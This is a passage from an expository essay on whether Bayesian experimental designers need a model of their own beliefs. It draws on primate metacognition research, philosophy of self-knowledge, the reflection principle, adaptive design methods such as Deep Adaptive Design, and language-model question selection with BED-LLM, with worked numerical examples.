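But a single designer's planning step can directly read the numbers that its updating step changes, with no copy in between. So two designers can make identical recommendations even though only one contains an epistemic self-model, and an inspector would have to look at the code to find out which.

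The pair of programs also helps to show when a designer really has to represent beliefs as beliefs. Suppose Planner has its own opinion about the theories and is at even odds, while Learner gives A a probability of 0.9. Planner expects a positive reading from the strong assay with probability 0.5. A positive reading would leave Learner with 0.095 bits of uncertainty, and a negative one would leave it at even odds, with 1 bit. Planner's average is

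0.5 × 0.095 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.548 bits,

which is more than the 0.469 bits Learner has now. Planner therefore expects the strong assay to make Learner less certain. This can't happen with a single set of probabilities, since the expected gain is then never negative. To get the result, Planner has to keep the probability of A separate from the probability that Learner gives to A. A lone designer has no use for that distinction as long as it takes its present beliefs at face value and expects to update them correctly.

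### Monkeys that decline a test

The third step, that the designer acts on representations of its beliefs, has a close parallel in animal research. Since the 1990s, psychologists have argued about whether monkeys that respond sensibly to uncertainty are aware of being uncertain. Psychologists usually call this awareness metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

In the standard test, which J. David Smith and colleagues have used mostly with macaques, a monkey makes a judgment about a stimulus on a screen, such as which of two lines is longer. A correct answer earns a reward, and a wrong answer leads to a short time-out. The monkey can also touch an opt-out symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques opt out more often as the judgment gets harder. People who take the same test behave similarly and report opting out because they knew they were unsure.

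Carruthers and Williams accept these findings but explain them as decisions about risk. When a judgment is hard, the monkey expects that either answer will probably lead to a boring time-out, so it prefers to move on. For example, suppose a reward is worth 1 point, a time-out −2 and opting out 0. If one line is longer with probability 0.9, choosing it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average. At a probability of 0.6, it is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the monkey does better to opt out. These probabilities are about the lines, so the monkey doesn't need to think about its own mind.

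People's reports are weak evidence against this explanation. Carruthers and Williams point out that people constantly interpret behavior, including their own, and may add the awareness of uncertainty when asked to explain themselves. Even a person who was aware of the uncertainty at the time may have opted out because of the uncertainty itself, not the awareness of it.

One experiment supports the risk account. Early studies found that capuchin monkeys, unlike macaques, did not use the opt-out symbol well, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lack metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might instead care less about risk, since a guess between two answers earns a reward half the time. In 2016 Beran and colleagues gave capuchins six items to choose from, so that a guess succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, and the monkeys began to opt out when it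 made sense. The result counts against the claim that capuchins can't respond to uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out metacognition, because a monkey that knew it was unsure would also have little reason to opt out when half its guesses were rewarded.

Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams, provide more direct evidence from a study of people. Autistic and non-autistic adults took an opt-out test modeled on the animal one and a test in which they stated their confidence in their answers. If both tests drew on the same awareness of uncertainty, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other. The correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the opt-out test but worse at judging their confidence, and skill at reading other people's minds helped predict performance only on the confidence test. Carruthers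 and Williams concede there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, one for each test. But the study weakens the inference from what people say about the opt-out test to what monkeys experience during it.

### Memory and the meaning of "metacognition"

Other experiments concern memory. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes one by Hampton, in which macaques saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. Their accuracy fell as the delay grew. When they could decline the test in exchange for a less preferred food, they declined more often after long delays. In a test by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys touched the picture they thought they had seen, then bet on their answer by choosing one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for an error, while the low-confidence icon always brought a small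 reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors.

Carruthers and Williams reply that a monkey needs a memory to succeed at Hampton's task, but does not need to monitor that memory. It expects to succeed if it still has the picture in mind, and otherwise the opt-out symbol looks better. They explain a similar result with chimpanzees the same way. The chimpanzees went to a food hopper after a correct answer but not after a wrong one, which required only judging whether the picture they had touched was the one shown before. The same explanation would cover the betting experiment.

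The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, however, counts the macaque results as strong evidence that these monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories. Carruthers had earlier proposed that a gatekeeping mechanism stops an animal from acting when two plans are almost equally strong and makes it look for more information. Supporters of the metacognitive view objected that a mechanism which assesses the results of first-order thinking is already metacognition. Carruthers and Williams answer that a process can control another without representing it. Attention, for example, controls perception but isn't called metacognition.

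Part of the disagreement is about what "metacognition" means. Proust (2019) attributes some of the resistance to animal metacognition to reading "knowing what one knows" as requiring concepts of knowledge and of mental states. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* separates declarative metacognition, which represents its own rules explicitly, from procedural metacognition, which monitors and controls thinking by simple rules of thumb, such as seeking more information when something is hard to remember. Both kinds require a private cue that arises inside the animal.

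An experiment designer plausibly has procedural metacognition, because it seeks information in response to an internal cue, the disagreement among its hypotheses. It has no declarative metacognition, because it contains no statement that it is unsure. By the procedural definition, then, the designer monitors itself, but this does not show that any part of its model is about the designer.

### Apes that look before choosing

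The task closest to experiment design gives an animal the chance to look before it acts. In the first version, from 2001, an experimenter hid food in one of two tubes, either in view of an ape or behind a screen. The ape could look into the tubes before touching one, and it got the food if it chose correctly. Three chimpanzees and three orangutans looked more often when the screen had blocked their view. On those trials, they found the food 82.9 percent of the time if they had looked and 45.1 percent if they had not. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the first tube they looked into was empty, they chose the other without checking it in 26.8 percent of cases.

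Twelve children aged about two and a half did a similar task with three tubes and stickers. When they had not seen where the sticker went, they found it 97.3 percent of the time if they looked first and 30.2 percent if they did not.

A Bayesian designer would do much the same. Let θ be the tube with the food and d the decision to look into the left tube. If a screen hid the placement of the food, the designer is at even odds, and one look into an open tube would give it one bit of information. If it watched the experimenter place the food and is 99 percent sure, a look would give it only 0.08 bits, which may not be worth the effort. Once it has seen that one tube is empty, it has nothing left to learn and takes the other. The variables in this model stand only for tubes, looks and food.

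Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, repeated the task with 26 gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes were very accurate when they had seen the food go in, but they were still more likely to check first when the stakes were high. Doubt about their own memory could explain this, but so could weighing the expected gain from checking against the effort. Suppose an ape is 95 percent sure of the location and looking takes effort equal to 1 unit of food value. Checking adds 5 percent of the food's value to the expected reward. That is half a unit for food worth 10, which is less than the effort, and 2 units for food worth 40, which is more. An ape can make this choice by considering that the food might be in the other tube, without considering that it might itself be wrong.

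Carruthers and Williams explain searching by what they call questioning attitudes. On their account, curiosity is a state whose content is a question, such as where the food is. Failing to find the information triggers curiosity, but the animal does not represent that failure. They cite experiments with infants who saw an object appear to pass through a solid wall. When given the object afterwards, these infants banged it on a surface, while infants who had seen an object float in the air dropped theirs repeatedly. Few people would say that a ten-month-old thinks it lacks knowledge about solidity.

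This account fits the designer well. Its θ, which can be A or B, works like the question of which theory is true, and the expected gain measures how much an assay would help answer that question.

The account does not fully explain how animals behave. Capuchins fail some tests in which they should look before acting, and pigeons often don't seek information they need, although the account implies that both have questioning attitudes. Carruthers and Williams attribute these failures to differences in cognitive style, a rather convenient explanation. They also propose a better test, in which people search for information while making explicit judgments of confidence. If searching is metacognitive, the two tasks should interfere with each other.

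The dispute about animals may continue for some time because nobody can directly inspect a monkey's variables, but anyone can list the designer's. The designer seeks information when it is ignorant and stops when it has enough, without representing its own ignorance. The third step of the argument overlooks the possibility that a system can act on its uncertainty without acting on a representation of it.

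### Learning what one believes by looking at the world

The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that people can report their uncertainty without looking inward. Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011) discusses a passage in which Evans imagines someone asking whether you think there will be a third world war. To answer, you consider "precisely the same outward phenomena" as you would if asked whether there will be one. You think about governments and armies rather than your own mind. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, ranks transparency accounts among the more promising explanations of self-knowledge of the last two decades.

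Evans's procedure is easy to build into a designer. The program prints 0.5 when asked how probable A is. It should also print 0.5 when asked how confident it is in A, and a programmer could send both questions to the same line of code. The program would then report its beliefs correctly without any model of them.

*Two Approaches to Transparency* (2011) raises the question of whether a person who answers "yes" to Evans's question has made a judgment about the world, which a listener then takes as evidence of what the speaker believes, or a judgment about their own mind, reached by thinking about the world. The designer with the shared line of code makes only a judgment about the world, since it cannot report how confident it was before the last reading. The present probability of A does not contain that information, and a program that can examine only the world has no record of its earlier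 probability.

If Evans is right, uncertainty does not presuppose self-knowledge, because people get self-knowledge from their view of the world. But his procedure also implies that any system that has opinions about the world and understands the words "I believe" can work out what it believes, even if its designers removed every description of the system from the training data. Designers who wanted to prevent self-reports would have to target its understanding of "I believe", because they could not remove its opinions without removing the science.

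### A model of oneself as a knower

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has a much richer idea of what modeling oneself as a thinker involves. *The myth of cognitive agency* (Metzinger, 2013) defines an "epistemic agent model" as a conscious representation of oneself as an individual who has knowledge of the world or can actively acquire it. He sums up the experience as "I am a knowing self". *The Problem of Mental Action* adds that this model contains a continuing prediction of one's future states of knowledge and an explicit representation of one's ability to bring them about.

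Some of his account sounds much like experiment design. He proposes that people direct their attention and reasoning by predicting how much they would learn from outcomes that have not happened. He also observes that such mental acts usually aim to change the thinker. After a successful calculation, the person has a new property, but the world does not. Likewise, the designer's assay changes the designer's probabilities and leaves the theories as they were. This is probably the best support for the fourth step of the argument, because it suggests that anything that pursues knowledge pursues a change in itself.

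But Metzinger argues that every representation of agency includes a model of the entity in control, a model of the goal, and a relation that connects the two. The designer has something like a model of the goal, since it ranks assays by how much uncertainty they would remove, but it has no model of an entity in control. Its relation connects assays to expected gains, and "this assay would bring 0.531 bits" doesn't identify who would run the assay or who would learn from it.

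A programmer could add the missing parts in purely functional form, leaving consciousness aside. The program would need an entry for a system that has beliefs, a list of the assays that system can run, and a rule for how its beliefs change when it runs one. The program could then compare running an assay itself with leaving it to a colleague, and predict whose uncertainty would fall. Whether the program would know that the entry describes itself is a separate question about self-locating knowledge. The additions would make no difference to the choice between the strong and the weak assay.

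So the fourth step holds only if "a model of itself" is meant in a weak sense. A machine that contains both Planner and Learner has such a model, since one part of it represents what another part believes. But it is still far from having an epistemic agent model, because nothing in it represents a single knower that can improve its own knowledge.

Metzinger doesn't think that people have an epistemic agent model all the time either. By his estimate, they lack control over their thinking for roughly two-thirds of their conscious lives, mostly because their minds are wandering, and the model collapses when the wandering begins. The mind can still do useful work during these episodes, such as consolidating memories and incubating new ideas. By contrast, he holds that deliberate inquiry in people comes with the experience of being the one who inquires. He leaves open whether that experience helps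 to control the inquiry or only accompanies it.

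## Predicting one's own later beliefs and choices

Metzinger's model of a knower includes a prediction of what that knower will believe later. Before it runs any experiment, a Bayesian designer can predict that its later beliefs will, on average, equal its present ones. If it plans several experiments, it may also have to predict which ones it will choose. In the standard method, the designer makes both predictions by assuming that it will update and choose correctly.

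### The average of later beliefs

From even odds, the strong assay will take the designer's belief in theory A to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the average of its later beliefs is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

which is its present belief. A designer that starts at 0.9 expects a positive reading with probability 0.82, and its average is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5, which is again 0.9.

This conservation of expected belief follows from Bayes' rule. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of its reading gives the joint probability of the theory and the reading, and summing these over all readings gives the prior. So a designer can't choose an assay that will, on average, make it more confident of A. It can choose how far its belief is likely to move, but if a small rise is likely, there must also be a small chance of a larger fall.

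The rule applies only to the designer's own forecast. A colleague who gives A a probability of 0.9 expects the strong assay to raise an undecided designer's probability of A from 0.5 to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. The colleague could therefore run the assay to make the designer more confident of A, which is a simple case of persuasion by choice of evidence.

### The chance of reaching a given confidence

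A designer might try to get around this by repeating an assay until it is confident of A and then stopping. Let p be its present probability for A, c the level it wants to reach, and r the chance that it gets there within some maximum number of readings. Each reading leaves the expected belief unchanged, so the average belief at the end is still p, even with the stopping rule. The cases in which the designer reaches c contribute at least r × c to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

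r × c ≤ p, so r ≤ p/c.

The limit is the same for any maximum number of assays, so it also holds when there is no maximum. If the designer starts at even odds, the chance of its ever reaching a probability of 0.95 is at most 0.5/0.95 = 0.526, whichever assays it picks.

The limit can be exact, for example when the designer keeps repeating the strong assay. Two more positive readings than negative ones raise the designer's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.988. If A is true, the positive readings are certain to get two ahead eventually. If B is true, the chance that they ever get one ahead is 1/9, and the chance that they ever get two ahead is 1/81. The overall chance of getting two ahead is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/81 = 0.506, which equals the limit of 0.5/0.988.

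Most of that chance comes from cases in which A is true. A designer that is 95 percent sure of A has odds of 19 to 1 on it, so among the cases in which the designer becomes that sure, A is true at least 19 times as often as B. If B is true, a designer that started at even odds therefore has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever becoming 95 percent sure of A.

In 1996, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked when a Bayesian investigator could design an experiment that was certain to move the probability of a chosen hypothesis in a chosen direction. They called this reasoning to a foregone conclusion, and gave conditions under which it cannot happen. The p/c limit also rules this out for any level above the starting belief, because the chance of reaching that level is less than 1. With repeated significance testing, however, an experimenter who applies a standard 5 percent test after every new observation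 and stops at the first significant result is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also considered an onlooker who agrees with the investigator about how the data arise but has a different prior. In the assay example, an onlooker who gives A a probability of 0.1 would put the chance of the designer reaching 0.95 at no more than 0.1 + 0.9/19 = 0.147. An onlooker already sure of A might be certain that the designer will reach 0.95.

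These results require probabilities to add up properly over infinitely many cases. Suppose someone claims to have drawn two whole numbers, each equally likely to be any positive whole number. By symmetry, you start at even odds on which is larger. Once you see the first number, you become certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first and infinitely many are larger. This happens whatever the first number is, so you could have predicted your change of belief before looking. A designer with a finite list of theories and readings never faces this problem.

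### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose a laboratory can start a project worth +1 if A is true and −2 if B is true, while doing nothing is worth 0. If A has probability p, starting the project has an expected value of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. At even odds the expected value is −0.5, so the laboratory should do nothing.

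If the laboratory can first run the strong assay for free, it starts the project after a positive reading, when the project is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and does nothing after a negative one. This raises the expected value from 0 to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The weak assay raises the probability of A only to 0.6, at which the project is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the laboratory does nothing after either reading and the expected value stays at 0.

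Good's proof relies on the fact that someone who has seen a result can still do what they would have done without it. Ignoring the result has the same expected value as never having seen it, and using the result can only improve on that. The rule that expected information gain is never negative is a special case, in which the payoff is the logarithmic score for a forecast.

The evidence must be free. The reasoner must also update by Bayes' rule, choose the best act given its new beliefs, and know in advance that it will do both. Otherwise it can't count on ignoring a result whenever that would be best.

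### Trusting one's later beliefs

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 about how people should regard their own later beliefs. Suppose you learned only that tomorrow you will give A a probability of r. According to his reflection principle, you should then give A that probability now:

p_now(A | p_later(A) = r) = r

Reflection demands more than conservation of expected belief because it treats each possible later belief as accurate, while conservation concerns only their average. A designer that uses the strong assay correctly satisfies reflection, since A is true in 90 percent of the cases in which the designer ends with a belief of 0.9 in A.

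Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. If you violate it, a bookmaker who knows your odds for today and your possible odds for tomorrow can offer you bets that each look fair at the time but together lose you money whatever happens.

Critics answered with cases in which it would be foolish to follow the principle. In 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tonight should not conclude now that they will be able to fly. The same year, William Talbott used an example of ordinary forgetting. A person who has just eaten spaghetti is sure of it, and expecting to have only a rough guess about that meal in a year gives them no reason to be less sure today. Christensen also rejected the betting argument, on the grounds that a husband and wife don't have to agree on odds just because a bookmaker could make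 a certain profit from their disagreement.

Van Fraassen compared stating an opinion to making a promise. Someone who promises to do something and adds that they probably won't has undermined the promise, and he saw a similar fault in people who don't stand behind their own later judgment. This may describe well what people owe one another when they announce opinions, but it doesn't make a drugged person's beliefs accurate. In 2009, Briggs defended a more modest version of the principle that applies only to people who are certain, among other things, that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence.

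Design programs can fail in both of the ways the critics describe. A fault in the updating code acts like the drug, and deleting old readings to save memory is a form of forgetting.

### Software that overreacts

Suppose the laboratory's software has a fault of the first kind. A positive reading from the weak assay should raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6, but the software raises it to 0.95. A negative reading should lower it to 0.4, but the software lowers it to 0.05. At 0.95, the software calculates the project's expected value as 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 and starts it, though the real expected value is still −0.2. Since half of all readings are positive, using the free evidence leads to an average loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

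| | Correct updating | Faulty updating |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in A after a positive reading | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Belief in A after a negative reading | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Average later belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How often A is true after a positive reading | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Project started after a positive reading | No | Yes |
| Expected value of running the free assay | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average fall in the software's own entropy (bits) | 0.029 | 0.714 |

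The average later belief is correct in both columns, so checking conservation would not reveal the fault. Checking reflection would reveal it, because A is true in only 60 percent of the cases where the software's belief in A reaches 0.95.

The standard calculation can't reveal it either. To value the weak assay, the designer applies Bayes' rule to each possible reading, gets 0.6 and 0.4, predicts that nobody will start the project, and concludes that the assay is harmless. That would be correct for an ideal updater with the same prior and likelihood, but the designer has no evidence that its own software is an ideal updater. Any self-model the standard method includes is assumed rather than learned.

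Engineers could let the program learn how it actually updates, for instance from a log of past readings and the beliefs that followed them. With an accurate log, the program would predict the jump to 0.95, calculate the weak assay's value as −0.1, and not run it.

The same knowledge could do harm in a program that chooses assays by how much entropy it expects them to remove. From its log, the program would expect the weak assay to remove 0.714 bits of its uncertainty and, if it handles the strong assay correctly, would expect that one to remove only 0.531 bits. It would choose the weak assay because that assay makes it overconfident. A score that compares beliefs with the truth would prevent this mistake. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.5 always scores −1, while the program's overconfident forecasts after the weak assay average 0.6 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.05 = −1.77. An accurate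 self-model therefore helps only if the program judges its predicted beliefs by their expected accuracy rather than their confidence.

### Two bits and two notebooks

A designer with more than one experiment to run also has to consider what it will choose next. Suppose two independent bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and θ is whether they differ. Reading either bit alone leaves θ at even odds, so the expected gain is 0, while reading both determines θ and gains 1 bit of information. The designer has two turns, and in each it can read one of the bits or run a test of θ itself, which is right with probability 0.6 and has an expected gain of 0.029 bits.

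A greedy designer runs the experiment with the largest expected gain at each turn. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of strategy myopic, meaning "a policy which fails to reason about its own future actions". Here the expected gains are 0, 0 and 0.029 bits, so the greedy designer runs the poor test. It makes the same comparison at the second turn and runs the test again, for a total expected gain of 0.057 bits.

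Batch design chooses all the experiments before any results are known. It treats a pair of experiments as a single larger one, so it can account for the 1 bit gained by reading both bits. No method can do better in this example, because the right second step doesn't depend on the first result.

In other cases, the best second experiment depends on the result of the first. Suppose θ is a fair bit written in one of two notebooks, chosen at random, and the other notebook contains a random bit. A card identifies the notebook containing θ. With two turns, the best plan is to read the card and then open that notebook, which gains 1 bit. A batch designer has to choose a notebook before seeing the card, so it picks the right one only half the time and gains 0.5 bits on average. Opening both notebooks without reading the card also gains 0.5 bits on average, because they settle θ only when they agree.

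The greedy designer again misses the best first step, which is to read the card. Reading the card alone gains 0 bits, while opening a notebook gains 0.189 bits because its entry matches θ in three cases out of four. The designer therefore opens a notebook first and then reads the card, which gains another 0.311 bits.

| Expected gain over two turns (bits) | Two bits and a poor test | Two notebooks and a card |
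|---|---|---|
| Greedy design | 0.057 | 0.5 |
| Batch design | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive design, planned ahead | 1 | 1 |

Greedy design is also adaptive, in that each choice can depend on earlier results. It does badly because it values each experiment as if it were the last.

### Where the later choice enters

To plan ahead, a designer has to value each experiment partly by what it makes possible later. Foster and colleagues prove that the total expected gain from a sequence of experiments is the sum of the gains expected at each step, so the designer can work through the steps recursively. Let b be its present beliefs and V_n(b) the most information it can expect from n more experiments. Then V_0 = 0 and

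V_n(b) = max_d { EIG(d; b) + E_y V_(n−1)(b′) },

where b′ stands for the beliefs after running design d and seeing result y. With two experiments left, this becomes

V_2(b) = max_d₁ { EIG(d₁; b) + E_y₁ max_d₂ EIG(d₂; b′) }.

The first maximum is the choice the designer faces now, and the second is its later choice, which it predicts separately for each possible first result. Reading the card is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, because the designer predicts that it will then open the notebook named on the card. Opening a notebook first is worth 0.189 + 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

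In the choice between the strong and the weak assay, the designer assigned no probability to d. Here the designer does forecast its second design. If the card says "left", it is certain that it will open the left notebook next. Neither greedy nor batch design needs such a forecast, which is one reason to consider batch design as a safety restriction.

The equation doesn't specify who will make the later choice. The card is worth the same if a technician takes over for the second turn and chooses well. If the technician always opens the left notebook, whatever the card shows, the designer should replace the second maximum with the technician's rule, and the card is worth only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 bits. So the recursive method needs a model of whoever chooses next, and by default it assumes that chooser makes no mistakes.

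A designer that relies on this default can do worse than one that never plans. Suppose θ is whether the number of 1s among three fair bits is odd, and the designer has three turns. Any two of the bits leave θ at even odds. The designer reads the first bit because it expects to read the other two. Engineers then switch it to greedy selection. Reading the next bit now has an expected gain of 0, while a poor test of θ has an expected gain of 0.029 bits, so the designer spends both remaining turns on the test. Its total expected gain is 0.057 bits. If it had been greedy from the start, it would have run the test three times, for an expected gain of 0.084 bits.

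The computation needed for exact planning also grows quickly. With ten assays, two possible readings for each and five turns, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. Rainforth and colleagues point out that methods for looking ahead add substantial computation to an already slow procedure.

### A policy that needs no posterior

Deep Adaptive Design does the expensive work before the experiment starts. Foster and colleagues train a neural network as a policy, a rule that takes the designs and results so far and returns the next design. One round of training works as follows:

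1. The program draws a value of θ from the prior.
2. The network chooses a design, the program simulates a result, and the network uses that result to choose the next design, until the experiment is over.
3. The program works out how much better the true θ predicts the whole record than other values drawn from the prior do.
4. It adjusts the network to increase that score.

The score is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the whole record under the true θ, and the denominator is the average of that probability over the true θ and L other values. On average, the score never exceeds the true information gain, and it gets closer to that gain as L increases. The program doesn't have to compute intermediate posteriors, because the uncertainty left after one step is the starting uncertainty for the next, so these amounts cancel in the sum. As in the predictive formula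 for a single experiment, it doesn't need the final posterior either.

In use, the network turns the record into a design without computing a posterior or an expected gain. Foster and colleagues tested it on three simulated problems. In the first, the network chose 30 places to measure a signal to locate two hidden sources. In the second, it chose 20 questions of the form "£R today or £100 in D days?" to learn how much a person discounts delayed rewards. In the third, it chose four times at which to count infected individuals to estimate an infection rate. The table gives the information gained. Where there are two numbers, they are lower and upper estimates.

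| | Deep Adaptive Design | Step-by-step Bayesian method | Fixed batch | Time to choose all designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sources | 10.9 to 12.4 | 8.8 to 9.1 | 8.8 to 8.9 | 0.05 s, against 8,963 s step by step |
| Delayed rewards | 5.02 to 5.12 | 4.45 to 4.54 | 2.52 | 0.09 s, against 25 s |
| Infection rate | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.005 s, against 1,935 s |

The network's lead on the infection problem is about the size of the statistical error. Its lead on the other two problems is clear, but may not come from planning. The step-by-step methods had to approximate the posterior after each result, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that poor approximations could explain part of the difference.

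A smaller test separates the two explanations. It had one source on a line, two measurements, and a prior centered on 0, which made it simple enough that the greedy choice could be calculated exactly. The greedy designer measures first at 0 and then goes left or right with equal probability. The trained network measures first at about −0.4 and always goes right afterwards. Its first measurement is less informative than the greedy one, but its two measurements together provide more information. The advantage can't come from errors in the greedy designer's posterior, so this test is better evidence of the value of planning than the larger ones.

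Foster and colleagues describe strategies like this as taking account of their own future decisions. This is directly true during training, because the simulated experiments contain the network's real later choices, mistakes included, whereas the recursive equation assumes ideal ones. Starting at −0.4 scores well only because the same network then searches to the right. After training, the network starts at −0.4 because similar starts scored well in training, without first working out what it will do at the second step. Byrnes drew a similar distinction between a system that foresees a good result and one that repeats what has worked.

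The network might still contain something like a belief. It encodes each pair of design and result as a list of numbers and adds the lists together, because the order of past results does not affect the best next design. The sum has to contain whatever information the next choice requires. Rainforth and colleagues note that the model and the record together fully determine the posterior, so a policy loses nothing by working from the record. They contrast this with Huan and Marzouk's earlier method, from 2016, in which the policy takes an explicit representation of the posterior as its input. An inspector could read the beliefs in that earlier system directly, but in Deep Adaptive Design would have to test whether the posterior can be recovered from the sum.

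The original version needs a formula for the likelihood, results that are independent once θ is known, and designs that vary continuously, so it cannot choose between two assays or two notebooks. A follow-up, Implicit Deep Adaptive Design, removes the need for a likelihood formula. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites several more recent successors, including ALINE and JADAI, which train a system to infer θ and choose designs together. A trained designer therefore doesn't need explicit beliefs, though some developers have added them back.

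### Language models that choose questions

A language model can also design experiments, with a question as the design and a person's answer as the result. Its beliefs are harder to identify than those of the two-assay program, because it has no stored prior over hypotheses. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) constructs a prior from the model's outputs. At each turn, the program prompts the model for a varied set of hypotheses, removes any that conflict with earlier answers, and gives the rest equal probability. It then has the model propose questions, estimates the expected information gain of each, and asks the one with the highest estimate.

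The program calculates the gain with the predictive formula. Suppose it is trying to identify a famous man born in the twentieth century. Using made-up values, the answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but only 0.17 bits would remain if the program knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the program knew who he was, so the gain is 0.01 bits.

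Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, using six language models and 100 targets in each of three categories. A second model that knew the target gave the answers. They compared BED-LLM with prompting the model to ask a good question, with prompting it to reason first, and with "Split", which picks the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly. They also removed parts of their method one at a time. The table gives the percentage of targets that GPT-4o identified by the end of the game.

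| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting with reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Split | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, model picks the question by judgment | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM, original formula for the gain | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM, beliefs not filtered | 25 | 52 | 19 |

BED-LLM improved on prompting alone by an average of 37.4 percentage points across all models and categories. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose only from 10 to 26 percent on Things, while Mistral-Large rose from 19 to 91 percent on Celebrities. All six models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models ask questions without help.

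The last row of the table is a real case of the faulty updater. Without the filter, the program takes its beliefs directly from the model's output given the conversation so far, and those beliefs often contradict the conversation. In one game the answers had established that the target was a man associated with civil rights, yet GPT-4o-mini's hypotheses included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The model can also be overconfident. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 hypotheses after two answers in another game, most of them were the same few famous names. Even careful calculation from such beliefs can make the results worse. The unfiltered version did worse than prompting alone in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and category.

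The row for the original formula is more surprising, because the two formulas for expected information gain always agree for a single coherent set of probabilities. A language model doesn't have such a set, because the joint probabilities it implies depend on whether it names a hypothesis before or after predicting the answer. The method of calculation therefore affects which question the program asks. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to uncertainty being harder to measure over an open-ended list of people or things than over a few possible answers.

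Their version of the original formula also breaks the conservation of expected belief. For each question, it averages the beliefs the model would state after each possible answer. A coherent designer's average would equal its present belief whichever question it considered, but the language model's average varies with the question. The program treats this average as its present belief, so that belief changes when it merely considers a question about nationality instead of one about profession.

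Choudhury and colleagues recommend choosing the formula partly by how the program will update in practice, because the best question to ask depends on the beliefs the program will actually form after the answer. Each formula amounts to a different guess about those beliefs. Using the predictive formula is equivalent to assuming that the program will update by Bayes' rule, while using the original one, as they implement it, is equivalent to assuming that the program will adopt whatever the model outputs once the answer is in the conversation. Their own program does something in between, and they judge that the filter brings it closer to Bayes' rule. The chosen guess is still a stipulated self-model, but its designers chose it by looking at how the system behaves.

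Their ideal question leaves the least average entropy in the program's later beliefs. Taken literally, that target has the same weakness as the program that learned about its own overreaction, because a question that made the model overconfident would score well. The 20 Questions results avoid this problem because they are based on the number of correct answers.

In a second task, the program asked five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films and then recommended ten. A language model played 200 users from written profiles and rated the recommendations. It rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those from prompting alone, although the difference was smaller than in 20 Questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. That is encouraging for use with real people, whose answers will also differ from what the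 questioner predicts, but no real people took part.

BED-LLM is greedy. Choudhury and colleagues say that a policy aimed at the final belief would be best, but that computing one usually takes too much computation. Zhang and colleagues (2024) and Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train the language model itself, using reinforcement learning to reward questions that lead quickly to a correct answer. A model trained this way can learn to ask a question that helps only two turns later, without calculating any gain or being told that it will also ask the next question.

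## Experimenters uncertain about their own instruments and computation

The standard calculation assumes that the designer will update correctly and, usually, that the equipment works as described. For example, it treats the strong assay's error rate of one in ten as a fixed number. A designer with reason to doubt its equipment can treat such numbers as unknowns and run experiments to learn about them.

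### A reader that may be faulty

Suppose the strong assay's result comes from a reader, a device that looks at the sample and reports "positive" or "negative". With probability 0.2 the reader is faulty and returns a coin flip whatever the sample contains. The designer adds a variable, r, for whether the reader works. If A is true, the probability of a positive reading is now

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

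and if B is true it is 0.18. At even odds, a positive reading raises the probability of A to 0.82 instead of 0.9, and the expected gain falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits.

The designer could first run a perfect calibration test, for example by giving the reader many samples whose correct results it already has. The test alone provides no information about A or B, but it has a 0.8 chance of showing that the reader works, in which case the assay provides the full 0.531 bits. If the reader is faulty, the assay provides nothing. The expected gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.531 = 0.425 bits, 0.105 more than without the test.

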